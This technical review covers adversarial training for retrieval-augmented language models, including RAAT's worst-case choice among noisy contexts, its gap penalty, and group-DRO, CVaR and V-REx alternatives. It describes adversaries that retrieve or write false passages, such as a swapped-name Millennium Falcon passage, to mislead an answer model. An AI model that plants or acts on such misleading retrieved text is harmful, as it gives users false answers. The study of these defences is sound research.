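# Adversarial training of retrieval-augmented language models: worst-case noise selection and co-trained attackers

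## Noisy retrieval, fixed-noise training and the min-max idea

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model reads them together with a question and writes an answer. This lets the model use facts that it never memorised or that have changed since its training, but many of the retrieved passages are useless or wrong. Adversarial training for RAG is a group of fine-tuning methods meant to make the model robust to such passages. During training, an adversary (a selection rule, a search model or a second language model) chooses which bad passages the model trains on, based on where the model currently fails. Ordinary fine-tuning on noisy data instead uses passages chosen before training starts.

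The word "generator" has two conflicting meanings in this literature. Most papers on RAG use it for the language model that writes the answer. In generative adversarial networks (GANs), a well-known design from image research, the generator is the network that produces fakes, and an opposing network learns to spot them. *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) draws on GANs but uses the RAG meaning, so its "Generator" has to withstand false documents written by an "Attacker". From here on, *answer model* means the language model that reads the passages and answers, *attacker* means a language model trained to write documents that make the answer model fail, and *fabrication* means a false or misleading document written by a language model.

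### What the search brings back

Many current search systems are dense retrievers. A neural network turns the question and every passage into vectors, and the system returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's vector. This score reflects how close a passage is to the question in topic, but not whether it contains the answer. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse that retrieves a passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse.

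Another question in the same paper is who owned the Millennium Falcon, the spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. The answer is Lando Calrissian. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a golden passage, which contains the correct answer, from three kinds of retrieval noise. An example of each for the Falcon question appears below. The golden text comes from Cuconasu and colleagues, and the other three are invented to fit the definitions.

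| Kind of passage | Example | How Fang and colleagues obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | Han Solo won the Millennium Falcon from Lando Calrissian in the card game sabacc. | A retrieved passage with the correct answer in it |
| Irrelevant noise | The blue whale feeds almost entirely on krill. | A random passage from the search results of another question |
| Relevant noise | The Millennium Falcon is a freighter that Han Solo flies with his co-pilot Chewbacca. | The best match among ten retrieved passages, leaving out golden ones |
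| Counterfactual noise | Han Solo won the Millennium Falcon from Boba Fett in the card game sabacc. | A golden passage with a wrong name in place of the answer |

Even the golden passage is no guarantee. One language model that read it, with nothing else in the context, answered "Han Solo".

Fang and colleagues tested six 2023-generation models with the golden passage alone and then with noise beside it. The noise lowered the share of exactly right answers by between 0.2 points (ChatGPT-3.5, irrelevant passage) and 13.4 points (Llama 2 7B, a small open model, counterfactual passage). ChatGPT-3.5 still lost almost 6 points to the counterfactual passage, so using a stronger model helped mostly against easier noise such as irrelevant passages.

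Cuconasu and colleagues found that on-topic passages without the answer lowered accuracy, but that adding random documents *raised* it by up to 35%. If that held generally, training a model to resist random passages would be wasted effort, but it does not seem to. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in the original set-up, which cut answers off at 15 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and gave chat models raw text without their usual chat format. When those constraints were loosened, accuracy without the random documents rose, and the benefit of adding them shrank or vanished, which showed that truncated and malformed answers had caused much of the effect. In tests by Fang and colleagues, a Llama 2 model of the same size lost about 9 points to irrelevant passages, so the safer reading is that off-topic text can lower performance but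 has little effect on most capable models.

On-topic noise can mislead a model by supplying a plausible wrong answer to copy. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 13B who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. Without retrieval, the model correctly answered Steve Burton. Given a passage about an actor named Jason Gerhardt, known for a character called Cooper Barrett, it answered incorrectly. They then examined such errors by hand, including cases from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. In those cases, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked search result, and 37% of the time when it was chosen at random. Unrelated text can therefore also cause errors without containing an answer to copy.

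### The training loss and the scores

Fine-tuning an answer model means adjusting its parameters $\theta$ so that the correct answer becomes more probable. Let $x$ be the question together with its passages, and $y$ the correct answer, a sequence of $|y|$ tokens. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood per token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

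Each term is the model's probability for the next correct token, given the context and the correct tokens before it. If "Lando" and "Calrissian" are one token each, then with the golden passage alone the model might give "Lando" a probability of 0.8 and then "Calrissian" 0.99, for a loss of about 0.12. If adding the Boba Fett passage lowers the probability of "Lando" to 0.1, the loss rises to about 1.16. Nearly all of this loss comes from the first token, which is typical of short factual answers, because the rest of the name is easy to predict once the first name is given. Zhu and colleagues sum the terms instead of averaging them. This gives long answers more weight in training but doesn't change which context is hardest for a given question, since the answer is the same length in every context.

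Besides its use in training, the loss is a graded measure of how badly a particular context misleads a particular model. An adversary can rank contexts by their loss even when all of them lead to the same final answer.

Papers mostly report two scores. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. F1 measures the overlap in words. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that the model produced, and $F1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Against the reference "Lando Calrissian", the answer "gambler Lando Calrissian" has an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.8. EM therefore measures answering style as well as knowledge, and a model fine-tuned on short answers gains EM partly by learning to be brief. Cuconasu and colleagues use a looser rule that accepts any response containing a reference answer. This rule can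 still reject a correct answer, such as "Roosevelt" when the list has only "President Roosevelt".

### Training on a fixed mixture

The obvious remedy for noisy retrieval is to include noise in the fine-tuning data. The standard example is Yoran and colleagues' RetRobust recipe, which aims to train a model that answers better when given a relevant passage and no worse when given an irrelevant one.

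The recipe needs only question-answer pairs and a search system. For each question it draws one of three passages with equal probability:

- the top-ranked search result
- a low-ranked result, at about rank 9 on average with Google
- a random passage, namely the top result for some other question

The passage goes before the question, and the model trains on the correct answer with the ordinary loss. One thousand questions from Natural Questions were enough to train Llama 2 13B. The training method updates only a small set of added parameters and took a few hours at most. For questions that need several steps, such as "Where did Isabella of Bourbon's father die?", a larger model first wrote out the intermediate questions and answers, and each step got its own passage, drawn the same way.

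In RetRobust the noise replaces the useful passage, so on many training examples the model has to answer from memory. If it doesn't know the answer, the training teaches it to make things up. To reduce this risk, Yoran and colleagues dropped single-step questions that a GPT-3 model could not answer, though they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the smaller model they trained knows the remaining answers. Fang and colleagues put the noise next to a golden passage, so the model has to pick the right source. Results from the two set-ups therefore reflect somewhat different skills.

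Yoran and colleagues also tried filtering passages without changing the answer model. A small classifier checked whether the passage supported the proposed answer, and if it did not, the system used the answer generated without retrieval. This stopped retrieval from doing harm, but it also discarded passages that would have helped. Training on the mixture did better than the filter wherever they tried both.

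The weakness of fixed-noise training is that someone has to choose the mixture of passages beforehand. Once a model has learned to ignore random passages, it has little left to learn from them, yet they still make up a third of the draws. The mixture also contains no deliberately false passages. Fang and colleagues object that the outcome depends heavily on the type and amount of noise, that a bad choice can make the model overfit, and that finding a good one takes many trial runs. Even a good mixture suits only one model at one point in training, because the proportions stay fixed while the model's weaknesses change.

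### From the average to the worst case

Written as an objective, RetRobust minimises an average. If $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are the question with its top-ranked, low-ranked and random passage, then drawing them with equal probability amounts to

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\mathcal{L}(\theta, x_k, y)\right]$$

Adversarial training replaces the average loss over noise with the maximum loss. The idea comes from image recognition, where changes too small for people to see can make a network misread a picture. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found a quick way to produce such changes. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then shifted every pixel by a small fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Because this takes only one gradient computation, they could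 make new adversarial images throughout training, always against the current version of the network.

Their control experiment strongly supports training on worst-case noise rather than random noise. A network for handwritten digits misread 89.4% of adversarial images, and adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. Networks trained on random pixel noise of the same size still misread 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. They attribute this to random shifts mostly cancelling out, so that the noisy image is often no harder than the clean one and sometimes easier. They describe adversarial training as a search for the hard cases among all the noisy images.

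Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its general form, the min-max objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the adversary may make. The inner step holds the network fixed and looks for the permitted change $\delta$ with the highest loss. The outer step holds that change fixed and takes an ordinary training step on the altered input. The inner step then repeats, because the worst change for the updated network may be different.

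If the inner maximum is small for an example, no permitted change can cause a large loss on it, which is a stronger guarantee than an average can give. The guarantee depends on how well the inner search finds that maximum, and it covers nothing outside $\mathcal{S}$. For images, Mądry and colleagues found some reassurance about the search. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the losses it reached were close together, with no outliers. Min-max training still requires someone to choose $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes the adversary may make, just as fixed-noise training requires someone to choose the noise proportions.

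### An adversary for text

The methods for perturbing images don't carry over directly to text. Pixels can be changed by small continuous amounts in a direction given by the gradient, but a passage about Lando Calrissian can't be moved one per cent of the way towards one about Boba Fett. Some methods shift the vectors that represent words inside the model, but the result corresponds to no actual text. An adversary for text therefore has to be discrete, which means it selects, retrieves or writes a passage.

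The perturbation must also leave the correct answer unchanged. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, found that an earlier synonym-swapping attack had turned "compelling" into "unconvincing" in a film review, which changes the verdict the model is supposed to recover. This is less of a problem in RAG, because adding a passage, even a false one, does not change who owned the Falcon.

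Ivgi and Berant also distinguished two ways to train on adversarial examples. *Offline* augmentation trains a model, generates hard examples against it, and then trains a new model once on the enlarged data. *Online* augmentation generates hard examples by attacking the current model at every training step. The researchers compared the two methods on film reviews (IMDB) and yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs (BoolQ), allowing only synonym swaps. The scores below are the percentage of examples for which neither of two search attacks found a swap that produced a wrong answer.

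| Added training examples | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1× |
| Offline, 12 random rewrites per example | 60.1 | 63.0 | 13× |
| Offline, found by search attack | 54.3 | 62.3 | 63× |
| Online, hardest of 1,000 random rewrites | 68.5 | 66.0 | 280× |
| Online, found by search attack | 78.9 | 68.7 | 216× |

Offline attacks took several times as much computing as random rewrites and did no better, presumably because they target a model that nobody goes on to use. The gain came from choosing attacks against the current model as it trained. RetRobust is closest to the random offline row, since it picks its noise without running the model it trains. Taking the worst of several random candidates at each step scored 3 points higher than that row on BoolQ and about 8 higher on IMDB, but took much more computing. The experiments used small classifiers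 and synonym swaps, so the figures do not transfer to RAG. They suggest, though, that random noise is harder to beat in text than it was in Goodfellow's digit experiments.

The remaining choice is how much freedom to give the adversary, and the methods below are ordered from least to most. The most constrained adversary picks the hardest of a few prepared contexts, as in RAAT, by Fang and colleagues. An adversarial retriever, a search model trained to find existing passages that mislead another model, can choose from a whole corpus. An attacker writes new text. The freest adversaries act over several search steps within one question. With a few prepared contexts, the inner maximum can be found exactly by computing the loss on each and taking the largest. Doing this for every question at every training step is infeasible with a corpus of 21 million passages, the size Cuconasu and colleagues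 used. For an attacker that writes new text, there is no fixed list of candidates to search.

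## Training on the hardest of several prepared contexts

In Retrieval-augmented Adaptive Adversarial Training (RAAT, 2024), Fang and colleagues give every training question four prepared contexts and use the answer model's current losses to choose which one it learns from. The texts stay fixed while the choice among them changes during training. Newer work on robust RAG, such as *Stable-RAG* (2026), still includes RAAT as a baseline.

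### RAG-Bench, the source of the contexts

To train and test the method, Fang and colleagues built a dataset called RAG-Bench from questions in three public collections, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQ. They used a dense retriever to fetch ten Wikipedia passages for each question and kept only the questions with at least two golden passages. They then drew 1,500 questions from each collection for training and 1,000 from each for testing.

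Fang and colleagues describe the labelling of passages as manual in the notes accompanying their code, but most of the process they describe is rule-based. A passage counts as golden if it is related to the question and a text search finds the answer in it. This search can accept passages that don't answer the question and miss ones that do. If the question is who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo, a passage about Lando Calrissian flying the ship at the Battle of Endor contains the right name but doesn't say who owned it. A passage in which Han wins the ship from "Lando" answers the question, but a search for the full name would miss it, and the passage could be labelled as relevant noise.

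ChatGPT supplied the wrong answers used to turn golden passages into counterfactual noise. Each question needs two golden passages because, with only one, the false passage would be a near copy of the true one beside it. In the paper's example, the question is how much money the film *Titanic* made. The golden passage gives $659.4 million in North America and $1.528 billion elsewhere, for a total of $2.187 billion. The counterfactual passage keeps the North American figure but gives $2.528 billion elsewhere and a total of $5.187 billion. The correct sum would be about $3.187 billion, so a careful reader could reject the passage without knowing anything about the film. Replacing a name can create a similar inconsistency when the rest of the passage still fits only the original answer.

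The two-passage requirement removed 49% of the test questions in Natural Questions, 48% in WebQ and 38% in TriviaQA. The search did worst on these questions. RAG-Bench scores therefore measure how well a model reads when the search has succeeded, but a deployed system also has to handle the questions that were removed.

### One training step

Call the four versions of a question $x_g$ (golden passage only), $x_i$ (golden plus irrelevant noise), $x_r$ (golden plus relevant noise) and $x_c$ (golden plus counterfactual noise). RAAT's starting point is the min-max objective with these four versions as the adversary's whole set of options:

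$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{k\in\{g,i,r,c\}}\mathcal{L}(\theta, x_k, y)\right]$$

Image researchers had already used the same rule. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) made one adversarial copy of each image for each type of attack, such as changing many pixels slightly or rotating the image. Their "max" strategy trained on the copy with the highest loss, and their "avg" strategy trained on all the copies.

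A single step of RAAT goes as follows:

1. The model reads all four versions of one question and computes the loss of the correct answer for each.
2. The selection rule finds the highest of the four losses, $\mathcal{L}_{\max}$, and the lowest, $\mathcal{L}_{\min}$.
3. The squared difference between them gives the gap penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = (\mathcal{L}_{\max}-\mathcal{L}_{\min})^2$.
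4. The highest loss and the weighted penalty together make the adversarial loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = \mathcal{L}_{\max} + w_{\text{reg}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$.
5. The optimiser updates the model on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAAT}} = w_{\text{ada}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} + w_{\text{cls}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is an extra loss for recognising the type of noise in the context.

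Fang and colleagues set the penalty weight $w_{\text{reg}}$ to 0.1, the adversarial weight $w_{\text{ada}}$ to 2 and the classification weight $w_{\text{cls}}$ to 1. They trained Llama 2 7B on the 4,500 questions for two epochs (full passes through the data), with a learning rate of 5e-6 and inputs of at most 512 tokens. They report 9,000 parameter updates, which is one question per update.

Training takes the maximum loss separately for each question, over its four versions. A question with a wrong reference answer will have a high loss in all four, but it gets only one update per epoch, so it can't take updates away from other questions.

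Suppose the model has these losses on the Falcon question. Each probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of "Lando Calrissian".

| Version | Loss | Probability per token | Role in the adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden only | 0.20 | 0.82 | Lowest loss, enters the penalty |
| Golden + irrelevant (blue whale) | 0.25 | 0.78 | None |
| Golden + relevant (Chewbacca) | 0.60 | 0.55 | None |
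| Golden + counterfactual (Boba Fett) | 1.20 | 0.30 | Highest loss |

The gap penalty is $(1.20-0.20)^2 = 1.0$, and the adversarial loss is $1.20 + 0.1\times 1.0 = 1.30$. The optimiser doubles this to 2.60 and adds the classification loss.

### The gradient of the gap penalty

Fang and colleagues added the penalty to keep the model from overfitting to one type of noise. They describe it as encouraging a more balanced optimisation. Its effect on the parameters is less straightforward, as the gradient shows. Write $\Delta$ for the gap $\mathcal{L}_{\max}-\mathcal{L}_{\min}$. The gradient of a maximum is the gradient of whichever term is largest, and the chain rule gives the rest:

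$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\max} + 0.1\cdot 2\Delta\,(\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\max}-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\min}) = (1+0.2\Delta)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\max} - 0.2\Delta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\min}$$

In the Falcon example $\Delta = 1$, so the gradient is 1.2 times that of the counterfactual (Boba Fett) version minus 0.2 times that of the golden-only version. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the first term lowers the loss on the counterfactual version and the second raises the loss on the golden-only version.

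So the model can reduce the penalty by getting worse on a version it handles well. If the golden-only loss rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the adversarial loss falls from 1.30 to about 1.29. In the extreme case, a model with a loss of 1.20 on all four versions would have an adversarial loss of 1.20. That is lower than the 1.30 of the model in the table, even though this model is worse on three versions and better on none.

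How often does this do real damage? Probably not often, because the clean context and the counterfactual one share a question, an answer and usually a golden passage, so an update that helps with one tends to help with the other. Let $g_{\max}$ and $g_{\min}$ be the two gradients. A small step of size $\eta$ on the adversarial loss changes the lowest loss by about

$$-\eta\left(1.2\; g_{\max}\!\cdot g_{\min} - 0.2\,\lVert g_{\min}\rVert^2\right)$$

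The lowest loss rises only if $g_{\max}\cdot g_{\min}$ is less than one sixth of $\lVert g_{\min}\rVert^2$. If the two gradients have equal length, the angle between them must be more than about 80 degrees. An easy version usually has the shorter gradient, so the required angle is usually even larger.

The coefficients depend on the gap. At a gap of 0.1 they are 1.02 and −0.02, so the method is nearly a plain maximum. At a gap of 3 they are 1.6 and −0.6, and the negative term pushes considerably toward a higher loss on the easy context. The published formula does not specify whether the gradient flows through the lowest loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\min}$. If an implementation treats $\mathcal{L}_{\min}$ as a constant, the negative term disappears and the penalty only enlarges the step on the worst version.

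The irrelevant and relevant versions, with losses of 0.25 and 0.60, don't contribute to the gradient of the answer loss. The update would be the same if the relevant version's loss were 1.19. The classification loss covers all four versions, but it trains the model to distinguish types of noise rather than to answer correctly.

### Which contexts had the highest loss

Fang and colleagues counted how often each version supplied the highest loss over the 9,000 updates. If the numbers on their chart follow the order of its legend, which fits their description of the result, the counts are these:

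| Version with the highest loss | Updates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Golden only | 1,758 | 20% |
| Golden + irrelevant | 1,371 | 15% |
| Golden + relevant | 2,706 | 30% |
| Golden + counterfactual | 3,165 | 35% |

On-topic noise accounts for about two thirds of the updates. This matches the tests on untrained models, where relevant and counterfactual passages did more harm than irrelevant ones.

Selecting the hardest context shifts the noise mixture only modestly, from equal shares of 25% to 20, 15, 30 and 35%. Anyone could set those proportions by hand, but a fixed mixture can't give each question the noise that is hardest for it at that point in training. A control run that assigned noise to questions at random in the same overall proportions would measure the benefit of selecting it per question, but Fang and colleagues did not include one.

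It is also odd that the clean context was the hardest of the four in a fifth of the updates. One likely reason is that once the model handles all four versions well, their losses are nearly tied, and the counts don't record the margin. Another is that the added passage sometimes helps. A counterfactual passage is a second golden passage with one detail changed, so the rest may still point the model to the right part of the topic.

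### Training without the penalty

To measure the penalty's effect, Fang and colleagues retrained the model without it and kept the rest of the method the same. Both models then answered the 3,000 test questions in each of the four conditions.

| Test condition | F1 with penalty | F1 without | EM with penalty | EM without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden only | 87.15 | 86.87 | 83.07 | 83.03 |
| Golden + irrelevant | 86.80 | 83.92 | 82.73 | 79.86 |
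| Golden + relevant | 85.14 | 84.69 | 81.00 | 80.57 |
| Golden + counterfactual | 86.29 | 87.02 | 82.10 | 82.80 |
| Average | 86.35 | 85.63 | 82.23 | 81.57 |

Without the penalty, F1 drops by 2.9 points under irrelevant noise, which accounts for nearly all of the difference, and rises by 0.7 under counterfactual noise. By exact match, the model answers about 86 fewer of the 3,000 questions correctly in the first case and about 21 more in the second. The loss looks real, but the gain is small enough to be chance, since another training run with a different random order could easily move the score by that much, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

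The natural explanation is that a hard maximum neglects easy groups, because it gives full weight to the worst version and none to the other three, however close they are. The model therefore trained most on counterfactual noise, which was most often the worst, and little on irrelevant noise, which seldom was. The counts above come from the full method, and the shares without the penalty may differ. The changes in test scores are consistent with this explanation.

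This neglect matters only if training on one kind of noise fails to carry over to another. In image recognition, whether it carries over depends on which two kinds are compared. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers that were more resistant to pixel changes were also more resistant to small local distortions of the image, but less resistant to rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh found that models trained with the "max" strategy usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher on each type of attack than models trained against that type alone. For text, the ablation suggests that learning to reject one kind of noisy passage does not fully carry over to another.

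Without the penalty, the model did worst on irrelevant noise out of the four test conditions, scoring 83.92 F1, while the full method did worst on relevant noise, scoring 85.14. Plain worst-case training therefore had a lower worst score than the modified version. In principle, the rule should correct itself. If training neglects irrelevant noise and the model gets worse on it, that version will at some point have the highest loss and the rule will select it. In this experiment the correction came too late or was too weak. Part of the reason may be that the rule only compares versions of the same training question. A model can have a low loss on every version of a question it has seen and still do badly on new questions with the same kind of noise.

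It is less clear why the penalty repairs the damage. Nothing in its gradient lowers the loss on an easy context. When the irrelevant version is the easiest of the four, the penalty raises its loss, and when it is one of the two in the middle, the penalty does not depend on its loss. The penalty helps directly only when the irrelevant version is the hardest by a wide margin, because the factor $1+0.2\Delta$ then enlarges the step. The negative term may also help by keeping the model from becoming overconfident on clean contexts. Retraining with $\mathcal{L}_{\min}$ treated as a constant would separate the two effects. Until someone does that, the ablation is decent evidence that the penalty helps against irrelevant noise, but weak evidence of how.

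The alternative is to train on the average of all versions instead of the hardest one. This covers every version, but part of the training goes to contexts the model already handles. In the image experiments of *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019), min-max training slightly outperformed averaging against several types of attack, but neither method was always best, especially when one attack was much stronger than the other. Some types of retrieval noise are likewise much harder than others, at least at the start of training.

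### The price of four losses

To find the maximum, the model has to read every version, so each step needs four forward passes (computing the loss) where ordinary fine-tuning needs one. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, usually costs about twice as much as a forward pass. On that rule of thumb, and ignoring differences in length, the costs per question compare as follows:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost relative to one version |
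|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one version | 1 | 1 | 1× |
| Plain maximum over four | 4 | 1 | 2× |
| Maximum with gap penalty | 4 | 2 | 2.7× |
| Train on all four | 4 | 4 | 4× |

Training on the plain maximum takes less compute than training on every version because it skips the backward pass for the versions it rejects. Full RAAT loses this advantage if its classification loss updates the whole model, since that loss requires a gradient from all four versions. Even then, a fourfold increase in compute is modest compared with Ivgi and Berant's training, which took 280 times as long because they picked the hardest of 1,000 rewrites at every step.

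The computation grows with the number of contexts, which limits how many types of noise the method can cover. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) argues that training against all seven types in one benchmark would take too much computing. Real search results also mix types, whereas RAAT never puts more than one noise passage into a context. Allowing every combination of three noise types would require eight contexts per question, and seven types would require 128.

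A model that is robust to each type of noise separately may still fail on combinations. Tramèr and Boneh proved, for a simple linear classifier, that combining pixel changes with a rotation makes a stronger attack than using either alone, even when each is scaled down to make room for the other. For images, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) avoids the growing number of candidates by using a single gradient-based attack that draws on all the perturbation types at once. Text passages can't be blended this way, so an adversary has to assemble each mixed context and measure its loss.

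### Why every context contains the answer

All four of RAAT's contexts contain a golden passage, so a high loss nearly always means that the model has misread the context and that a better reader could lower the loss. This makes it sensible to train on the context with the highest loss.

The counterfactual version comes closest to breaking this condition. The model sees one passage in which Han Solo wins the ship from Lando Calrissian and another in which he wins it from Boba Fett, and the context may not show which is correct. The model then has to remember the fact from its earlier training or notice a flaw in the altered text, such as the sums in the *Titanic* passage. It might also use the order of the passages. Fang and colleagues don't report whether they shuffled them, and if the golden passage always came first, the model could succeed by always believing the first passage. RAAT's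 high score under counterfactual noise therefore may not carry over to internally consistent false documents that can appear anywhere in the list.

Now suppose that someone adds a fifth context with no answer in it, only the passage about blue whales. If the model doesn't know who owned the Falcon, its loss there might be 4.0, a probability of about 2% per token. That is by far the highest of the five. The penalty becomes $(4.0-0.2)^2 = 14.44$ and the gradient becomes

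$$1.76\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{no answer}} - 0.76\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{golden only}}$$

The Boba Fett context, which could have taught the model something about reading, drops out of the answer loss. The update instead makes "Lando Calrissian" more probable after a passage about whales. Better reading cannot lower this loss, so the model can only memorise the answer, which risks teaching it to make things up, as in RetRobust. The push against the clean context has also grown almost fourfold. On each later pass, the rule would choose the whale passage again until the model had memorised the fact.

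Training on the hardest context works better when the model already knows the answer. Its loss without a golden passage is then moderate, and training on that context teaches it to fall back on memory when the search fails. RetRobust's fixed mixture limits the harm from unknown facts that its question filter misses, because it draws the unhelpful context only some of the time. Selecting the context with the highest loss removes that limit, because the loss is highest when the model has neither the fact in memory nor a passage that supplies it.

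No published experiment seems to have included answer-free contexts in worst-case selection, but Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested them as fixed noise in *Revisiting Robust RAG*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with an irrelevant passage for every question, taken from the search results of another question. When tested with the top five search results, the model averaged an exact match of 45.9% over four question collections. This was close to the 46.0% reached after training on golden passages and about three points below the best simple choice, training on the top search result, which reached 49.2%. Exact match scores both an invented name and an admission of ignorance as zero, so these results don't show whether the training made the model more likely to invent answers. A worst-case method that includes such contexts would probably need a different target answer for them, such as a statement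 that the passages do not contain the answer.

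## Softer alternatives to training on the single worst context

RAAT's answer loss trains on at most two of the four contexts for each question, and its ablation suggests that training only on the worst context can neglect the easier kinds of noise. Softer methods train the model on several contexts at once but still favour the difficult ones. Most of them come from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model to do well on the worst of several plausible data distributions, not only on the one its training examples came from.

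In RAG, each type of noise can serve as one such distribution. All the golden-only contexts form one group, all the contexts with irrelevant noise another, and so on. If $L_k(\theta)$ is the average loss of group $k$ over all questions, the robust objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{q}\; \sum_{k} q_k L_k(\theta), \qquad q_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k q_k = 1$$

The adversary now sets weights $q_k$ on the group losses $L_k$. A weighted average of the losses can't exceed the largest loss, so the adversary puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, and the inner maximum is $\max_k L_k$. Softer rules limit how far or how fast the weights can move.

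RAAT takes the maximum loss for each question and then averages over questions, whereas this objective first averages the losses within each noise type. Suppose one question has a loss of 1.2 with counterfactual noise and 0.6 with relevant noise, and a second has losses of 0.4 and 1.0. RAAT trains on the counterfactual version of the first question and the relevant version of the second. Both noise types average 0.8, so the group objective treats them alike. It doesn't match the noise to each question, but it does respond when the model gets worse at one type of noise across the whole dataset.

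### A weight for each group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical algorithm for this objective, usually called group DRO. It keeps a weight for each group and raises it exponentially with the group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

$$q_k \leftarrow \frac{q_k\, e^{\eta L_k}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{\eta L_j}}$$

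The model then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, and the two updates alternate. The rate $\eta$ controls how quickly the weights react.

If the four losses from the Falcon example (0.20, 0.25, 0.60 and 1.20) are treated as group averages, one update from equal weights with $\eta = 1$ gives weights of about 0.16, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.43. Counterfactual noise gets the most weight, but the model still trains on the other three groups. If the losses never changed, five updates would put 94% of the weight on counterfactual noise, close to a hard maximum. In real training, its loss would fall, and weight would begin to move to another group once that group had a higher loss.

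A rate of 1 is only for illustration. Ma, Ma and colleagues used 0.02 for a related method in *Task-level Distributionally Robust Optimization for Large Language Model-based Dense Retrieval* (2024). At that rate, one update on the Falcon losses would leave all four weights between 0.248 and 0.254, so the weights would reflect many steps rather than chance variation in one batch.

At each step, an earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues picked the group with the highest average loss. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings and credit their own algorithm's gradual update with fixing this. They prove that their algorithm converges, but only for convex losses, and a language model's loss is not convex.

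Updating group weights gradually also adds little training time. At each step, the algorithm can draw one example from one group, update that group's weight and scale the gradient by it, which took less than 5% longer than ordinary training. In RAG training, the model would process one version of each question per step, whereas using a hard maximum requires processing all four.

### The worst fraction and the spread

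Conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits how much weight a group can get. It is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, which for $m$ equally likely groups is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{b}\left\{\, b + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0,\, L_k - b)\right\}$$

The threshold $b$ separates the groups that count toward the average from those that don't. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the Falcon value is the average of the two highest losses, $(0.60+1.20)/2 = 0.90$. Setting $\alpha = 1/4$ gives the highest loss alone, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the average of all the losses.

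V-REx, from Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, instead adds the variance of the group losses to their sum:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{V-REx}}(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} L_k(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_m)$$

In the example, the losses sum to 2.25 and their variance is about 0.16. In the objective's gradient, each group's gradient has the coefficient $1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}(L_k - \bar L)$, where $\bar L$ is the mean loss, here 0.56, so groups with above-average loss get more weight. When $\beta$ exceeds about 5.5, the coefficient of the golden-only group becomes negative and training raises that group's loss, as RAAT's gap penalty does.

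The table shows how each rule divides the gradient among the four contexts, scaled so that every row adds up to about 1.

| Rule | Golden only (0.20) | Irrelevant (0.25) | Relevant (0.60) | Counterfactual (1.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| V-REx, $\beta = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Group DRO, one update at $\eta = 1$ | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
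| CVaR, worst half | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hard maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hard maximum with gap penalty | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| V-REx, $\beta = 10$ | −0.20 | −0.14 | 0.30 | 1.05 |

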